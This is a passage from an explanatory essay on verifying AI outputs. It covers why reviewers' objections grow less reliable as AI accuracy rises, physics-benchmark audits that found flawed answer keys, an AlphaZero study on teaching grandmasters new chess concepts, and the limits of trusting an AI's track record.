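The reviewer objects 68 times, but only 19 of the objections, or 28 percent, are correct. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the reviewer's verdict is final, 950 of the 1,000 decisions will be right. In that case, the review lowers accuracy from 98 to 95 percent, even though the reviewer catches 19 of the 20 errors.

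The objections are still useful if they lead to a second review. Only one of the 932 accepted answers is wrong, compared with more than a quarter of the disputed ones. If a second reviewer is equally careful and makes independent mistakes, she will uphold about 18 of the correct objections and only two or three of the mistaken ones. Nearly nine in ten of the upheld objections will then be correct, though in practice two reviewers with the same training will often make the same mistake.

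The reviewer's objections become less reliable as the AI improves, even if the reviewer is as good as ever.

| AI's accuracy | Correct objections, if the reviewer misjudges 5% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 28% |
| 99.5% | 9% |

An explanation that makes answers easier to verify can reverse this by reducing the reviewer's errors. If an AI is right 98 percent of the time and a reviewer misjudges only one answer in 200, about 80 percent of the reviewer's objections will be correct.

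Physicists ran into this problem in October 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, GPT-6 Astra with web search and other tools, solved 49. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found that the experts' own solutions had subtle errors and that Astra's answer was correct in each case.

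The same answer key would have been much more reliable for grading a weaker system. The open model GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the 50 problems. If an answer key misgraded 5 percent of answers from a system at that level, about 96 percent of the answers marked wrong would still be wrong.

A larger audit found that most objections to a strong model's answers were unsound. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. The model had made an error on 8 of them. The grader had rejected a correct answer on 4, and the question or its official answer was defective on the other 86. Across six physics tests, the physicists attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model.

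The model wasn't necessarily right in all the other cases, because a defective question may have no single right answer. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four. Some of the graders' mistakes were much simpler. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), even though it equals the official answer, √6P/18.

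As with a surrogate, checking only the disagreements misses any mistake that the model and the answer key share. Two people are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance in a long calculation. But Chandra and colleagues note that some of their experts had used AI tools on the problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

Some of the genuine errors were easy to spot without redoing the physics. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the three numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The answer should have been their sum, but the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. A reviewer who couldn't derive any of the three numbers could still have noticed that the last step didn't answer the question. An objection this specific is much more useful than a general feeling that an answer looks wrong, because someone else can check it.

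### Teaching instead of summarising

A reviewer can also learn to understand more of what the AI knows, instead of relying on summaries that reduce its analysis to what they already understand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas that only AlphaZero had, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

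AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring continuations of the game. In each position, the researchers compared the numbers inside its network for the continuation it preferred with the numbers for continuations it rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher weighted total at each step, with as many weights as possible set to zero. For example, if three of the internal numbers are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one, the weights 0, 1 and 0 give totals of 5 and 3. These weights measure something that the preferred continuation has more of. The researchers call such a set of weights a concept. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

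Most of the concepts this produces are useless for teaching because they apply to only one position or people already know them, so the researchers filtered them twice.

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
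- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more closely, which eliminated another 27.1 percent.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn from the examples alone.

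| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles they learned from, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

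All four grandmasters improved, but the study is too small to show how well this kind of teaching works in general. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. By the usual formula, results that vary this much have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

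The experiment with grandmasters also lacked a comparison group. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they gave some copies random positions from AlphaZero's games instead of positions that shared a concept, and those copies improved much less. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the grandmasters could have improved by learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less easily influenced. Their study, which they call a proof of concept, makes it plausible that experts can learn something from a network's internals that nobody has put into words.

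Teaching each concept took hours of a world-class expert's time, and it can also pass on mistakes. The filters test whether a student can learn to agree with AlphaZero and whether an idea is new to people, but not whether the idea is right. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. In chess this matters little, because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. If an AI taught economists a new concept about inflation, they would need some other reason to think the concept was true.

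### Trusting a track record

AlphaZero's victories give people a reason to trust its moves without an explanation. The confidence figures that Bansal and colleagues showed people worked in a similar way. For the review tasks, they had adjusted the figures to match how often the AI was right on other reviews, so 90 percent confidence meant that the AI had been right on about nine in ten of the reviews given that figure. Seeing these figures helped people as much as any of the explanations did.

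Hurricane forecasts are close to an ideal case for this kind of trust. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and nobody can follow all the arithmetic behind a predicted path. But forecasters update their predictions every six hours, for up to five days ahead, and anyone can soon check them against where the storm went. Suppose an AI model's 200 three-day forecasts in a season miss by 90 kilometres on average, while an older model's miss by 120 on the same storms. A forecaster has good reason to prefer the AI model without knowing why it does better.

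A track record can also show how far to trust a forecast. The US National Hurricane Center publishes maps with a cone around a storm's predicted path. The cone is drawn wide enough to have contained about two thirds of the center's forecast errors over the previous five years. A family deciding whether to evacuate can use it without knowing any meteorology.

Even this record contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The 200 forecasts might come from only 15 storms, and if the model is wrong about the winds steering one storm, it may miss in the same direction a dozen times in a row. The average is also weak evidence of how well the model forecasts rare kinds of storm. Fok and Weld compare a user in this position to a photographer with an automatic camera. The automatic setting is usually right, but experienced photographers override it in snow because they know it goes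 wrong there. Someone who always follows the AI can never be more accurate than it is, so people can improve on it only if they know where its record doesn't apply.

A short track record leaves a lot of uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate from about 89 percent to more than 99 percent. A user needs to see about 300 similar cases without an error to be 95 percent confident that an AI errs less than 1 percent of the time. The past cases also have to resemble the new one. Chandra and colleagues stress that their problems were well-defined calculations, and that current systems are much worse at choosing which problems are worth solving. A track record on such calculations is therefore little evidence of how well an AI chooses problems.

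The outcome data also has to be reliable. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it refused would have. Its network could wrongly refuse thousands of good customers, and its record could still look excellent. Decisions can also change the outcomes, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Many of the analyses that people would most like to verify have no track record to check. A government that asks an AI how a pension reform will affect the economy over 40 years will see only one outcome, too late to guide its decision, and won't know how much of it the reform caused. It can check the short-term predictions, such as how many people will retire next year. But an AI could predict next year's retirements very well and still be badly wrong about birth rates, which have little effect on a pension system in the first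 year but a large one by the fortieth.
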